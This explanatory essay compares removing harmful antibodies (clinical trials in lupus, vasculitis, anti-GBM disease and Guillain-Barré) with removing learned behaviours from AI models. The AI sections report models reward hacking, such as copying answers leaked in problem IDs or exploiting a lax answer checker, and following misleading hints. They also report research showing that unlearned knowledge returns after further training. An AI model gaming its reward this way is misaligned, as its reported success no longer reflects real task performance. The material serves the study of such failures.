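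Larger studies followed in 2026. *Hope for people with severe autoimmune diseases thanks to cell therapy* (2026), an announcement by FAU, the university in Erlangen, describes CASTLE as the largest trial so far of CAR-T cells in autoimmune disease. The trial included patients with lupus, systemic sclerosis (which hardens the skin and organs) and inflammatory muscle disease. *CAR-T paper takes it up a notch* reports that most of them reached drug-free remission. According to the Lupus Foundation of America, all participants stayed off steroids and other immunosuppressive drugs for the 24 weeks of observation. In June, *CAR-T drives lasting remission across rheumatic diseases* (Garrett, 2026) described three more early studies with similar results, including one in rheumatoid arthritis.

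None of these reports describes a comparison group. Taubmann and colleagues' results are unlikely to be chance remissions, because so many treatments had already failed, but their series is small. CASTLE's 24 weeks are also too short to settle whether the treatment eliminates the source of the harmful antibodies. B cells typically took about 21 weeks to return in the Erlangen patients, so a 24-week trial leaves little time to see whether patients stay well afterward. The strongest evidence is still the ten patients who stayed well for up to four years.

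### Antibody levels under removal and drugs

The simplest evidence that drugs prevent antibodies from returning comes from an early series of lupus patients. Antibodies rebounded after removal in five patients, but stayed down in three who then took cyclophosphamide. The production equation predicts this pattern, but with so few patients and no random assignment, other differences between them could also explain it.

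Biesenbach and colleagues measured antibody levels in ten patients with anti-GBM disease. In the one patient in whom they tracked antibody production, it became negligible during drug treatment. In all ten, the antibody became undetectable within two to nine immunoadsorption sessions. Its average level fell from 73.6 units per millilitre at the start to 7.8 after a month, and in nine patients it did not return.

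Removal alone cannot explain results that last this long. One woman was first treated with immunoadsorption and a steroid, but fell ill again a month after the sessions ended. She then took a short course of cyclophosphamide and had no further symptoms in ten years. Her case shows that lasting remission in this disease need not depend on lasting treatment, though tests found no antibody during her second episode, so we can't conclude that the drug stopped a rebound. Another patient relapsed after eight years and recovered with cyclophosphamide.

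Removing antibodies by plasma exchange may also help to end their production. Biesenbach and colleagues cite earlier work by Peters and colleagues in which plasma exchange and cyclophosphamide together shortened the period of antibody production more than either did alone. In the production equation, removal does not affect production, so this finding, if correct, would require a mechanism that the equation leaves out.

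### Trials in lupus

Researchers who want to know whether removal helps patients already taking drugs have to give everyone the drugs and add removal for half of them. Physicians began to use plasma exchange for lupus in 1976, and several reported that patients improved, but they had no comparison group. Lewis, Hunsicker and colleagues (1992), in *A Controlled Trial of Plasmapheresis Therapy in Severe Lupus Nephritis*, then tested it in 86 patients with severe kidney inflammation and found that adding it to drugs brought no benefit. All patients took high-dose steroids and cyclophosphamide for eight weeks and then gradually reduced the steroids, and 40 of them also had twelve plasma exchanges in the first four weeks (Pohl, Lan and Berl, 1991, *Plasmapheresis does not increase the risk for infection in immunosuppressed patients*).

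One response was that the timing had been wrong, and that physicians should exploit any overshoot by giving cyclophosphamide just after an exchange. Euler, Schroeder and colleagues had reported treatment-free remissions in severe lupus after this sequence. Euler and Schroeder also helped test it in a randomised trial.

In *Randomized controlled trial of pulse/synchronization cyclophosphamide/apheresis for proliferative lupus nephritis*, Wallace, Goldfinger and colleagues (1998) gave 18 patients six courses of cyclophosphamide over eight months, along with the steroid prednisone. Nine also had three daily plasma exchanges before each course. After two years, two of the nine patients in each group had kidney failure and three were in remission. Antibodies against DNA improved within the exchange group, but no difference between the groups was statistically significant.

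The trial had only nine patients in each group, so it could have detected only a very large effect. It does not refute synchronised treatment, but it does not support the striking results of the earlier reports. Together with the trial by Lewis and colleagues, it suggests that in lupus nephritis a faster fall in antibodies during the first weeks makes little difference to the kidneys years later.

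### Trials in vasculitis

ANCA-associated vasculitis is an inflammation of the small blood vessels that can destroy the kidneys and cause bleeding in the lungs. It is associated with antibodies against proteins in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The disease progresses faster than most lupus, so removing the antibodies should have a better chance of helping.

An early trial, MEPEX, seemed to confirm this. It compared plasma exchange with extra intravenous steroids in 137 patients with severe kidney disease, all of whom also received standard drugs. *Is There Still a Role of Plasma Exchange* reports that 69% of the exchange group were free of dialysis after three months, against 49% of the steroid group. The exchange group also had less kidney failure at one year, but the benefit was no longer clear after a median of almost four years.

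PEXIVAS, a much larger trial, had a less favourable result (Walsh, Harper and colleagues, 2020, *Plasma exchange and glucocorticoids in severe ANCA-associated vasculitis*). It enrolled 704 patients at 95 centres in 16 countries. All took steroids and either cyclophosphamide or rituximab. Half also had seven plasma exchanges within two weeks, each of about one and a half plasma volumes. Over a median follow-up of 2.9 years, 28.4% of the exchange group and 31.0% of the others died or developed permanent kidney failure. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.13), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the rate to a 13% increase.

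The gap was somewhat wider after one year, at 19.9% against 24.1%. If removal only delayed harm, one would expect an early advantage that shrinks later, and MEPEX also shows this pattern. But in PEXIVAS the difference at one year could also be due to chance. Walsh and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of about a third, and it was too small to confirm or rule out a smaller benefit.

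Plasma exchange continued to be used in this disease after the result. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Plasma Exchange and Glucocorticoids in Severe ANCA-Associated Vasculitis* advises against it for most patients with severe kidney disease, but supports keeping it for patients bleeding into their lungs until a trial tests it in that group. Walsh and colleagues found no sign that exchange worked better in the 191 patients with lung bleeding, but only 61 of them had severe bleeding.

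### Faster removal in anti-GBM disease

Speed is most likely to matter in anti-GBM disease, and imlifidase can help show whether it does because it works faster than plasma exchange. In *Endopeptidase Cleavage of Anti-Glomerular Basement Membrane Antibodies in vivo*, Uhlin, Szpirt and colleagues (2022) gave a single dose to 15 patients whose kidneys had almost failed. Six hours later, antibody levels were below the test's threshold in all of them. All 15 took steroids and cyclophosphamide, but the antibodies came back in ten, who then had plasma exchange, starting a median of 6.5 days after the dose.

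Such a quick rebound can happen without overshoot. Rebound here means only that antibodies returned, whether or not they reached their old level. With a half-life of 21 days and unchanged production, an antibody would recover to 19% of its original level in 6.5 days, which a test could easily detect in a patient who started with a high level. Cyclophosphamide had not yet had time to reduce production much.

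After six months, ten of the 15 patients (67%) were alive and did not need dialysis. Uhlin and colleagues compared this with 18% of 50 earlier patients who had received standard treatment, including plasma exchange. The comparison was weak because the trial excluded people who had been on dialysis for more than five days, and 67% of its patients were on dialysis at the start, compared with 82% of the earlier ones.

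A randomised trial, GOOD-IDES-02, then assigned 25 patients to imlifidase followed by standard treatment and 25 to standard treatment alone. The manufacturer, Hansa Biopharma, reported in *Hansa provides update on Pivotal Phase 3 trial* (2025) that the trial missed its main endpoint, kidney function at six months. About 60% of the imlifidase group did not need dialysis, close to the earlier result, but the control group did similarly well. Hansa Biopharma gives a rate of 20% to 25% for past patients, so without a control group, imlifidase would have seemed to more than double the share of patients who did not need dialysis.

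The trial tested whether removing antibodies within hours is better than removing them over days. Both groups had immediate and intensive plasma exchange, so the result does not show that removal is useless in anti-GBM disease. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Hansa falls short in bid to push EU-approved kidney transplant drug*, suggested that the enzyme and plasma exchange may have overlapping effects, leaving little for the enzyme to add when exchange starts early. With 25 patients in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit.

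### Infection and other side effects

The main risk of suppressing antibody production is infection, because the suppressed cells also make protective antibodies and help to fight microbes in other ways. In the lupus trial by Lewis and colleagues, 74% of patients on drugs alone had at least one infection. Pohl and colleagues counted 1.15 infections per 100 weeks in that group and 1.22 in the group that also had plasma exchange. Both rates are about one infection every 20 months, so removal added little or nothing to the risk.

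Reducing the dose of a drug can reduce the harm it causes. Walsh and colleagues also compared two steroid schedules in PEXIVAS, one of which gave less than 60% of the standard total dose over six months. In the first year, 27.2% of patients on the lower dose had a serious infection, compared with 33.0% on the standard dose. Rates of death and kidney failure were similar. Some of the standard dose had therefore been causing infections without protecting the kidneys.

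Infection can also kill a patient whose treatment has worked. Biesenbach and colleagues report that one of their ten patients died of a fungal infection after his anti-GBM disease was under control. McAdoo and Pusey recommend preventive treatment against fungal mouth infections and a form of pneumonia during intensive therapy. They also list infertility and later cancers among the risks of cyclophosphamide, and diabetes, bone loss and psychosis among those of steroids.

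CAR-T therapy concentrates most of the risk in a few months, and a patient who stays well afterwards avoids the infections that years of immunosuppressive drugs would have caused. In Taubmann and colleagues' study of eleven patients, six had cytokine release syndrome, a reaction in which activated immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins, but all the cases were mild or moderate. Nine had a temporary shortage of neutrophils. Most later infections were mild, though one patient needed hospital treatment for viral pneumonia. Eleven patients are too few to reveal rare complications. In CASTLE, severe shortages of white cells typically lasted two weeks or less, according to ASTCT (2026), the American society for cell therapy.

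### When removal buys useful time

The trials are consistent with the production equation. Production determines the antibody level in the long run, and removal makes a difference only in the weeks before the drugs take full effect. A patient benefits from removal only if the antibody would have done serious, irreversible damage in those weeks. Adding removal to drugs did not help in lupus nephritis, where damage usually builds up over months or years. Removal alone did not help in the sham-controlled trial in mild lupus either.

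Anti-GBM disease is the strongest case for removing antibodies while drugs suppress their production, because the antibodies can destroy the kidneys before cyclophosphamide takes effect. McAdoo and Pusey cite a series of 71 patients who all had plasma exchange, steroids and cyclophosphamide. Their kidney function one year later depended heavily on how early treatment began. Of the patients who started with moderately reduced kidney function, 95% still had working kidneys, compared with only 8% of those who already needed dialysis.

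Direct evidence that plasma exchange prevents this is weaker than its place in standard treatment suggests. McAdoo and Pusey know of only one small randomised trial. Antibodies fell faster with exchange and kidney outcomes tended to be better, but the groups differed in the severity of their kidney damage from the start. The other evidence is observational. Among 448 Chinese patients, those who had exchange died at less than a third of the rate of those who did not, after adjustment for other differences. In a French study of 122 patients, each additional session was associated with 13% lower mortality. Part of this association could arise even if exchange had no benefit, because patients must survive long enough to have more sessions. A large trial comparing exchange with no exchange would answer the question, but few physicians would withhold it from patients whose kidneys may fail within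 days.

Some people who need a kidney transplant have antibodies that would attack almost any donated kidney, so their antibody level must be low when the organ arrives. Removing the antibodies makes the operation possible, but the kidney then has to survive any that the patient makes afterwards. Bestard (2026), in *Imlifidase Opens a Transplant Window, With Oriol Bestard, MD, PhD*, reported a trial in which such patients received the enzyme imlifidase before a transplant, and 90% were alive with a working kidney after one year. The trial had no randomised control group, and Bestard said it left open questions about antibody rebound and about which immunosuppressive drugs to combine with imlifidase.

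By contrast, a patient who has lost both kidneys to anti-GBM disease can usually wait for a transplant on dialysis. McAdoo and Pusey advise at least six months without detectable antibodies before the transplant, because in older series the disease recurred in up to half of patients who still had antibodies at surgery. A brief drop in antibody levels right after plasma exchange would not meet that condition.

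### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In Guillain-Barré syndrome, plasma exchange works without drugs that suppress antibody production. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, often after an infection, and weakness spreads through the body, sometimes until the patient cannot breathe unaided. Most patients reach their worst point within four weeks. The attack then usually ends on its own, and the nerves slowly recover.

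In 1985 the Guillain-Barré Syndrome Study Group published a North American trial that randomly assigned 245 patients to plasma exchange or supportive care alone. After four weeks, 59% of the exchange group had improved by at least one grade on a disability scale, compared with 39% of the control group. The median time to walking unaided was 53 days with exchange and 85 days without it. The patients knew which treatment they had received, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of a month.

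Removal alone is enough in Guillain-Barré syndrome because the immune attack stops around the time antibodies would otherwise return. Steroids, which suppress antibody production in other diseases, do not speed recovery. It is less certain that patients improve because antibodies are removed. Researchers can identify a responsible antibody in only some patients, and plasma exchange also removes complement and other proteins that take part in the attack. Patients benefit most when treatment starts within the first week or so, before the attack has done most of its damage.

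## What corresponds to the antibody and to its source in an AI model

A physician can identify the harmful antibody and the cells that make it, but a language model has no parts with these roles. Anyone using the comparison has to assign them. Two ways of doing so are reasonable, and they often lead to different conclusions about whether a treatment has removed the antibody's counterpart or eliminated its source.

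In the *output reading*, harmful outputs are the antibodies and the weights are the plasma cells. The weights produce an output each time someone sends a prompt, so deleting one harmful output does not prevent the next. In the *training reading*, the antibody is a learned component, meaning whatever change in the weights makes the model behave harmfully. The source is the training data and rewards that produced that change.

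### One model under both readings

Wang and colleagues' model learned to copy the answer from a problem's ID number. If its developers fine-tune it on problems with false IDs and correct solutions until it ignores the ID, they have ended the source in the output reading, because the weights no longer produce copied answers and no further suppression is needed. In the training reading they have removed only the component, because the leaked answers are still in the reinforcement learning dataset and copying them still earns the reward. If the developers resume training on that dataset, the model can learn to copy again.

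If they instead delete the IDs from the dataset and leave the model unchanged, they remove the source in the training reading. But the model keeps copying, because a learned component does not break down by itself as an antibody does.

The source can also lie in the reward. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number as correct, and the model learned to put a minus sign in front of its results.

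Sometimes neither the data nor the reward is faulty on its own. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and added a hint to each, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right a quarter of the time, no better than a guess among four options, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers. One equation describes both outcomes:

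ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s records whether an answer follows the hint, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers that follow the hint tend to gain probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under selection. Answers that followed the hint gained probability because they were often correct, although the reward did not depend on the hint. The source was the correlation between following the hint and being rewarded. Deleting a few bad examples or a faulty line of the reward program would not have removed that correlation.

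### Which reading fits which question

The output reading suits questions about a model whose weights will not change, such as whether chatbot users can still get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request. It may be enough for a company that only runs a finished model. The training reading suits questions about what happens when someone trains the model further or trains a new one on the same data. A developer that regularly updates its models or publishes the weights needs this reading as well, because a change that holds under every prompt may not survive the next round of training.

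### Methods that leave the weights unchanged

The simplest methods act on the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. An instruction is extra text in the prompt, such as "ignore the problem ID". A filter is a separate program that checks each output and blocks the harmful ones. Neither changes the weights or the data and rewards that shaped them, so anyone who can run the model without the instruction or filter gets the old behaviour back at once. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models had really lost private information, and did not test instructions for this reason.

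Instructions can fail even while they are in place. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and told them that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. Every hint, even the dog's, made the suggested answer more likely. A warning not to trust the source weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Two of the models still favoured answers suggested by a predictor that the prompt described as never right.

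An instruction can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that telling a model to act as if it did not know an obscure person's address means writing the address into the prompt.

Another method acts inside the model while it runs. As the model processes text, each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations. Some behaviours go with a shift of these numbers in a particular direction. To estimate that direction, researchers can average the activations over cases in which the model copies a hint, average them again over cases in which it does not, and take the difference. They scale the result to length 1, call it v, and subtract it from the activations h at every token:

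h′ = h − (h · v) v

The product h · v measures how far the activations extend along v, and h′ has no component in that direction. Later layers compute the answer from h′. The method needs only the contrasting examples, and it does not change the weights that produced the shift. It also removes anything useful that the model encodes along the same direction. Developers can build the subtraction permanently into the weights, but this does not change the training data or rewards.

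### Methods that change the weights

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on a set of unwanted examples, F. Most versions also use a set of examples, R, on which the model should stay good:

θ ← θ + η · ∇[L(F) − λ · L(R)]

θ is all the weights, η is the step size, L is the average loss on a set, and ∇ is the slope with respect to each weight. The number λ sets how much the examples in R count, and setting λ = 0 gives plain gradient ascent. For the ID-copying model, F would contain problems with false IDs and the copied answers.

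The gradient-ascent objective rewards the model for moving away from the unwanted answer, but not towards anything in particular. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about a fictitious author's books. A model that had never trained on that author invented a plausible title, which is how a model should behave after forgetting. A model that had collapsed repeated the word "keen". The objective ranks the repetition higher because it is less likely than the invented title.

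The unwanted answer may also remain detectable at the bottom of the model's ranking. Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step.

Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers avoids the first problem because it supplies the answer the model should give. It shifts the weights to make those answers more likely but leaves the dataset and reward behind the original behaviour unchanged. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models questions with a hint and trained them to give the answer they had given without it. In Gemma-2-2B, this eliminated at least three quarters of the cases in which a wrong hint of the trained kind overturned a correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was the weakest of the four methods they compared. With all four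 methods, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones.

Fine-tuning data can be a source. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) found that models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it.

Reinforcement learning can penalise the behaviour directly. Soubki and colleagues suggest the reward

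r′ = r − λ · s

where r is the reward for the task, s again records whether the answer follows the hint, and λ is now the size of the penalty. Suppose a model cannot solve a four-option problem, and the hints are right half the time. Copying the hint earns 0.5 on average and guessing earns 0.25, so training favours copying. With the penalty, copying earns 0.5 − λ and guessing earns 0.25 − 0.25λ, because a guess matches the hint a quarter of the time. Guessing pays better once λ exceeds one third. If the hints are right 90% of the time, λ has to exceed 0.87. The penalty also falls on a model that solves the problem and happens to agree with the hint.

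A penalty makes the behaviour less likely without deleting it. Developers usually add a second penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Guo and colleagues show that in the ideal solution, a reward of R for choosing the hinted answer multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(R/β). A penalty of λ is a negative reward, so it divides the odds by e^(λ/β). If λ is twice β, an answer that had a probability of 90% falls to 55%, because the penalty offsets the starting model's preference but doesn't remove it.

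In the training reading, the penalty outweighs the original incentive but leaves it in place. *IR³* (2026) describes several alternatives for models that learned to exploit a flawed reward. Developers can drop the part of the reward that encourages the exploit, subtract that part as a penalty, or fine-tune the model on clean answers selected from its own output. Only dropping the faulty part removes the source. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) combines a penalty with data in which hints support right and wrong answers equally often. The balanced data might not have been enough by itself, because in Soubki and colleagues' four-option questions, hints that were right half the time still taught the models to copy them.

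Retraining from scratch is the most thorough method. Developers delete the unwanted data, start from new random weights and repeat the training. This is usually too expensive for a large model. Lu and colleagues cite a cost of more than 100 million dollars for training GPT-4. Liu describes a cheaper variant, in which developers split the data into N parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. But current language models depend on learning from all their data together.

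It is also hard to find everything that needs deleting. Liu gives the example that Biden was the US president, which appeared in news articles, books and casual messages. The model can relearn this fact from any copy the developers miss. Hint-following may be even harder to trace, because the parts of the model that carry hints to the answer already exist after pretraining, according to Gupta and colleagues. Repeating only the reinforcement learning, without leaked answers, would therefore not produce a model immune to hints.

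The table classifies the methods under both readings, assuming that each works as intended.

| Method | Outputs as the antibody | Learned component as the antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Removal, repeated for every output | No effect |
| Instruction | Suppression of production while it is in the prompt | No effect |
| Subtracting a direction as the model runs | Suppression of production | No effect |
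| Gradient ascent | Ending the source | Removal |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | Ending the source | Removal |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Ending the source | Removal, and suppression of production while the penalty applies |
| Retraining without the data | Ending the source | Removal and ending the source |

### Why a behaviour has no single place in the weights

A plasma cell makes one kind of antibody, and a drug can target the cell through a protein on its surface. By contrast, each training step in an AI model slightly adjusts a great many weights, and each weight takes part in many computations. A learned behaviour is therefore spread across weights that also serve other purposes, so developers cannot simply delete them.

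The pattern can be concentrated in a few parts of the model. Gupta and colleagues studied a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In models already trained against hints, they reset these heads to the values the heads would have had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

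Hint-following passes through these heads, but two of the four training methods weakened it mainly by changing earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement by copying the attention weights from one block of those layers into the original model. The heads stayed in use. Even in this fairly simple case, finding where the behaviour passes through the model was not enough to show where training had weakened it.

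The place can also vary with the input. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that had trained on a set of questions about invented authors with one that had never seen them. The second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers correctly. When the researchers replaced its activations at a single layer with those of the first model, it predicted all of them. The first model's activations therefore already determined each token partway through its layers, at a depth that varied widely between tokens. The study tested facts rather than habits, but the result suggests that an intervention at one fixed layer will come too early for some inputs and too late for others.

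### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

AI researchers apply the word "unlearning" to almost all of these methods. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this is too loose. They would keep the term for one goal, which starts from the training data D and a precisely specified part of it, F, whose influence someone wants to delete:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

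The updated model should be nearly indistinguishable from one that developers retrained with F left out. Yoon and colleagues list five other aims that go by the same name: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training refusals and filtering the model as it runs. They consider these useful, but none of them guarantees a match with the retrained model.

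Yoon and colleagues are mainly concerned with measurement. Many tests count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the original answers, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. They imagine a company that trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove their influence. The model would pass the test if it refused those particular problems but kept the skill it gained from them. Tests can also fail a model that has forgotten the data, because even a model retrained without that data may answer a "forgotten" question correctly from other data.

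In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) also want to separate two meanings of "unlearning", but they keep the word for the other meaning. They call the goal in the formula above "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. The model to match is then one that never trained on any example of that behaviour, including examples nobody has found.

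Untraining and unlearning would have very different results for the ID-copying model. If its developers identified only 1,000 of the 24,379 leaked answers, successful untraining would produce a model that had trained on the other 23,379, and it would still copy. Successful unlearning, in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense, would produce a model that had never seen a leaked answer. Developers want unlearning when a behaviour is harmful, but it is harder to define because they can rarely list every example that taught the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that no such list exists for some general abilities. Hint-following that arises in pretraining may be one of them.

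Both definitions call for comparison with a retrained model. Because retraining a large model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to use a substitute, such as a copy of the model from before it saw the unwanted data, provided they say so. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each paper stated which goal it meant and tested for that goal. To test claims that an influence is gone, they recommend fine-tuning the model after removal and checking whether the lost behaviour comes back more readily than in the comparison model.

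## Behaviour that returns because removal only hid it

A removal method can stop a model from showing a behaviour while leaving most of what produced it in the weights. Later training can then bring the behaviour back, even if the new data are unrelated to it. Researchers have shown this most clearly for facts, which are easy to keep out of the later training data. The evidence on harmful habits is newer and more mixed.

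### The relearning test

Fine-tuning a model on the removed material might uncover that material or just teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by holding back some of the removed facts. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
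2. Apply the removal method to both groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose a removal method is applied to two unrelated groups of facts, T and V, and the model is then retrained on T. Training on T cannot teach the model anything about V, so if the model can answer questions about V again, the answers were still in its weights. Training on T can uncover them because the same removal method hid both groups, probably in much the same way.

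The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the weights would have come out the same whichever year was right, because then nobody could extract the answer from them. Deeb and Roger write this as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so they measure a recovery rate instead:

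recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The researchers applied three removal methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model: gradient ascent, RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on unwanted topics, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and covered the years of twentieth-century events, exam material, and hazardous biology and computer security. Group T had 628 questions and group V had 157. The recovery rate was above 88% in every case where the model had kept its other abilities. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the model still recovered most of the event years.

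A model without the knowledge would still have a recovery rate above zero, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing gets about 25% right. The researchers also tried invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen them reached 31.2% on V after training on T. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, complete removal would give a recovery rate of roughly 30%.

Deeb and Roger also tested a model that had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, not in pretraining. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers removed nearly all of this information, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU again did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, experiments that create a harmful behaviour by fine-tuning and then remove it will overstate how well removal works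 on anything learned in pretraining.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model in which the knowledge had to remain after unlearning. They taught the model birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them while changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

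A high recovery rate is strong evidence of hiding, but a low one doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some would not uncover the rest. A model can also fail to recover because the unlearning broke it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions, produced with RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while several that seemed to resist relearning had collapsed in general ability.

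The split into T and V also requires independent facts. Nobody can divide a habit such as copying hints into parts that reveal nothing about each other, so researchers have to train on unrelated data or compare the model with one that never had the habit.

### Comparison with a model that never learned it

Three recent studies of ordinary forgetting, in which later training displaces what a model learned earlier, make this kind of comparison or directly measure what remains. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models relearned lost facts faster than they learned matched new facts in every run. Models that had practised the same questions with wrong answers had no such advantage, so the faster relearning came from traces of the facts themselves, not from practice at answering that type of question.

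Such traces can be small. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that first learned German and then switched to another language, as an adopted child might. It later relearned German to a fixed level of accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on German, so most of the relearning was ordinary learning. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers.

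The traces that remain can also be large. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that a model had learned but could no longer state in answer to any test question. When the model had learned them from repeated statements, about 69% of the original gain in their log-probability remained. Many of the wrong answers gave the most recently learned fact. The newer fact had replaced the older one in the answer but displaced it much less in the weights.

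### Why unrelated training brings knowledge back

Knowledge that seems to have been removed can return after further training on general text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied unlearning to biology knowledge in two open-weight models and then fine-tuned them on general web text. One version of Llama 3 scored 69.6% on biology questions originally, 13.6% after unlearning and 69.5% after the fine-tuning. A model that had lost its biology knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so the 13.6% suggests that the model was often failing to answer. Web text contains some biology, but it is unlikely to have retaught the subject to almost exactly the old level.

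*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner control. It used questions about invented authors to score how much of the removed text a model could still produce. After a small Llama model had gone through RMU, training it only on text about other authors raised its score from 0.105 to 0.412. A model retrained from scratch without the unwanted authors stayed at 0.06 after the same training, so that training had taught nothing about them. The rise after RMU was much smaller in a model about three times as large, from 0.054 to 0.123.

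Part of the reason lies in how training changes a weight. In a simple layer, the weight W connects an input x to an output z, and its gradient is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) · x

If x is zero for all the new training text, the weight does not move. Ordinary text can therefore undo a removal only where the removal changed weights that ordinary text also uses. Chen and colleagues found that this overlap predicted recovery better than the total distance the weights had moved. Their measure of overlap had a rank correlation with recovery of −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction.

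The gradient explains which weights can move, but not why they would move back towards their earlier values. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer networks small enough for their weights to be read directly. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true". A neuron that detects this clause has visibly larger weights on those four inputs. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network only on the others, and checked whether it once again recognised the erased clause at least 80% of the time.

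How often the clause returned depended on how the researchers had erased it. It returned in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, and in 83% after they subtracted the weight change that training on the clause produces. Both methods had left the pattern of weights for the clause almost unchanged. The third method, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause. The new network's weights had a different pattern, and the clause returned only when the researchers trained the network on it directly.

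Kodama and colleagues then compared the direction in which erasure had moved the weights with the direction in which later training moved them. They measured how closely the two lay along the same line, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a clause with four inputs, random movement would score about 0.4 on average. The measured values were between 0.96 and 1.00, so training reversed the erasure. Values were almost as high for clauses that nobody had erased, which suggests that training repaired a general disturbance and restored the erased clause along with the rest. Whether large models behave like this is unknown, because nobody can read their weights in the same way.

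In language models, the shared part can be the form of a sentence. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of fictional authors. A typical question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions with the same wording that asked for the full names of different authors.

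The second dataset consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, even though the first contained those names, as in a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. After gradient ascent at one strength, the second dataset restored names with a few updates, while the first restored none.

The names returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the wrong words. Every answer began with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on that phrase more than on the name. Once harmless training restored the phrase, the model produced the name again. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both, and with enough unlearning the names did not return. They also found that, with equal training steps, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry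 Potter as text about Harry Potter did. An earlier benchmark study had attributed such recovery to shared topic, but it had used more training steps for the on-topic datasets.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general account. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. Unlearning mainly changes the few strong directions, and these are also the easiest to restore. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that later training reverses in direction k is

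recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · t)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. When a strong direction has recovered by 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by about 2%.

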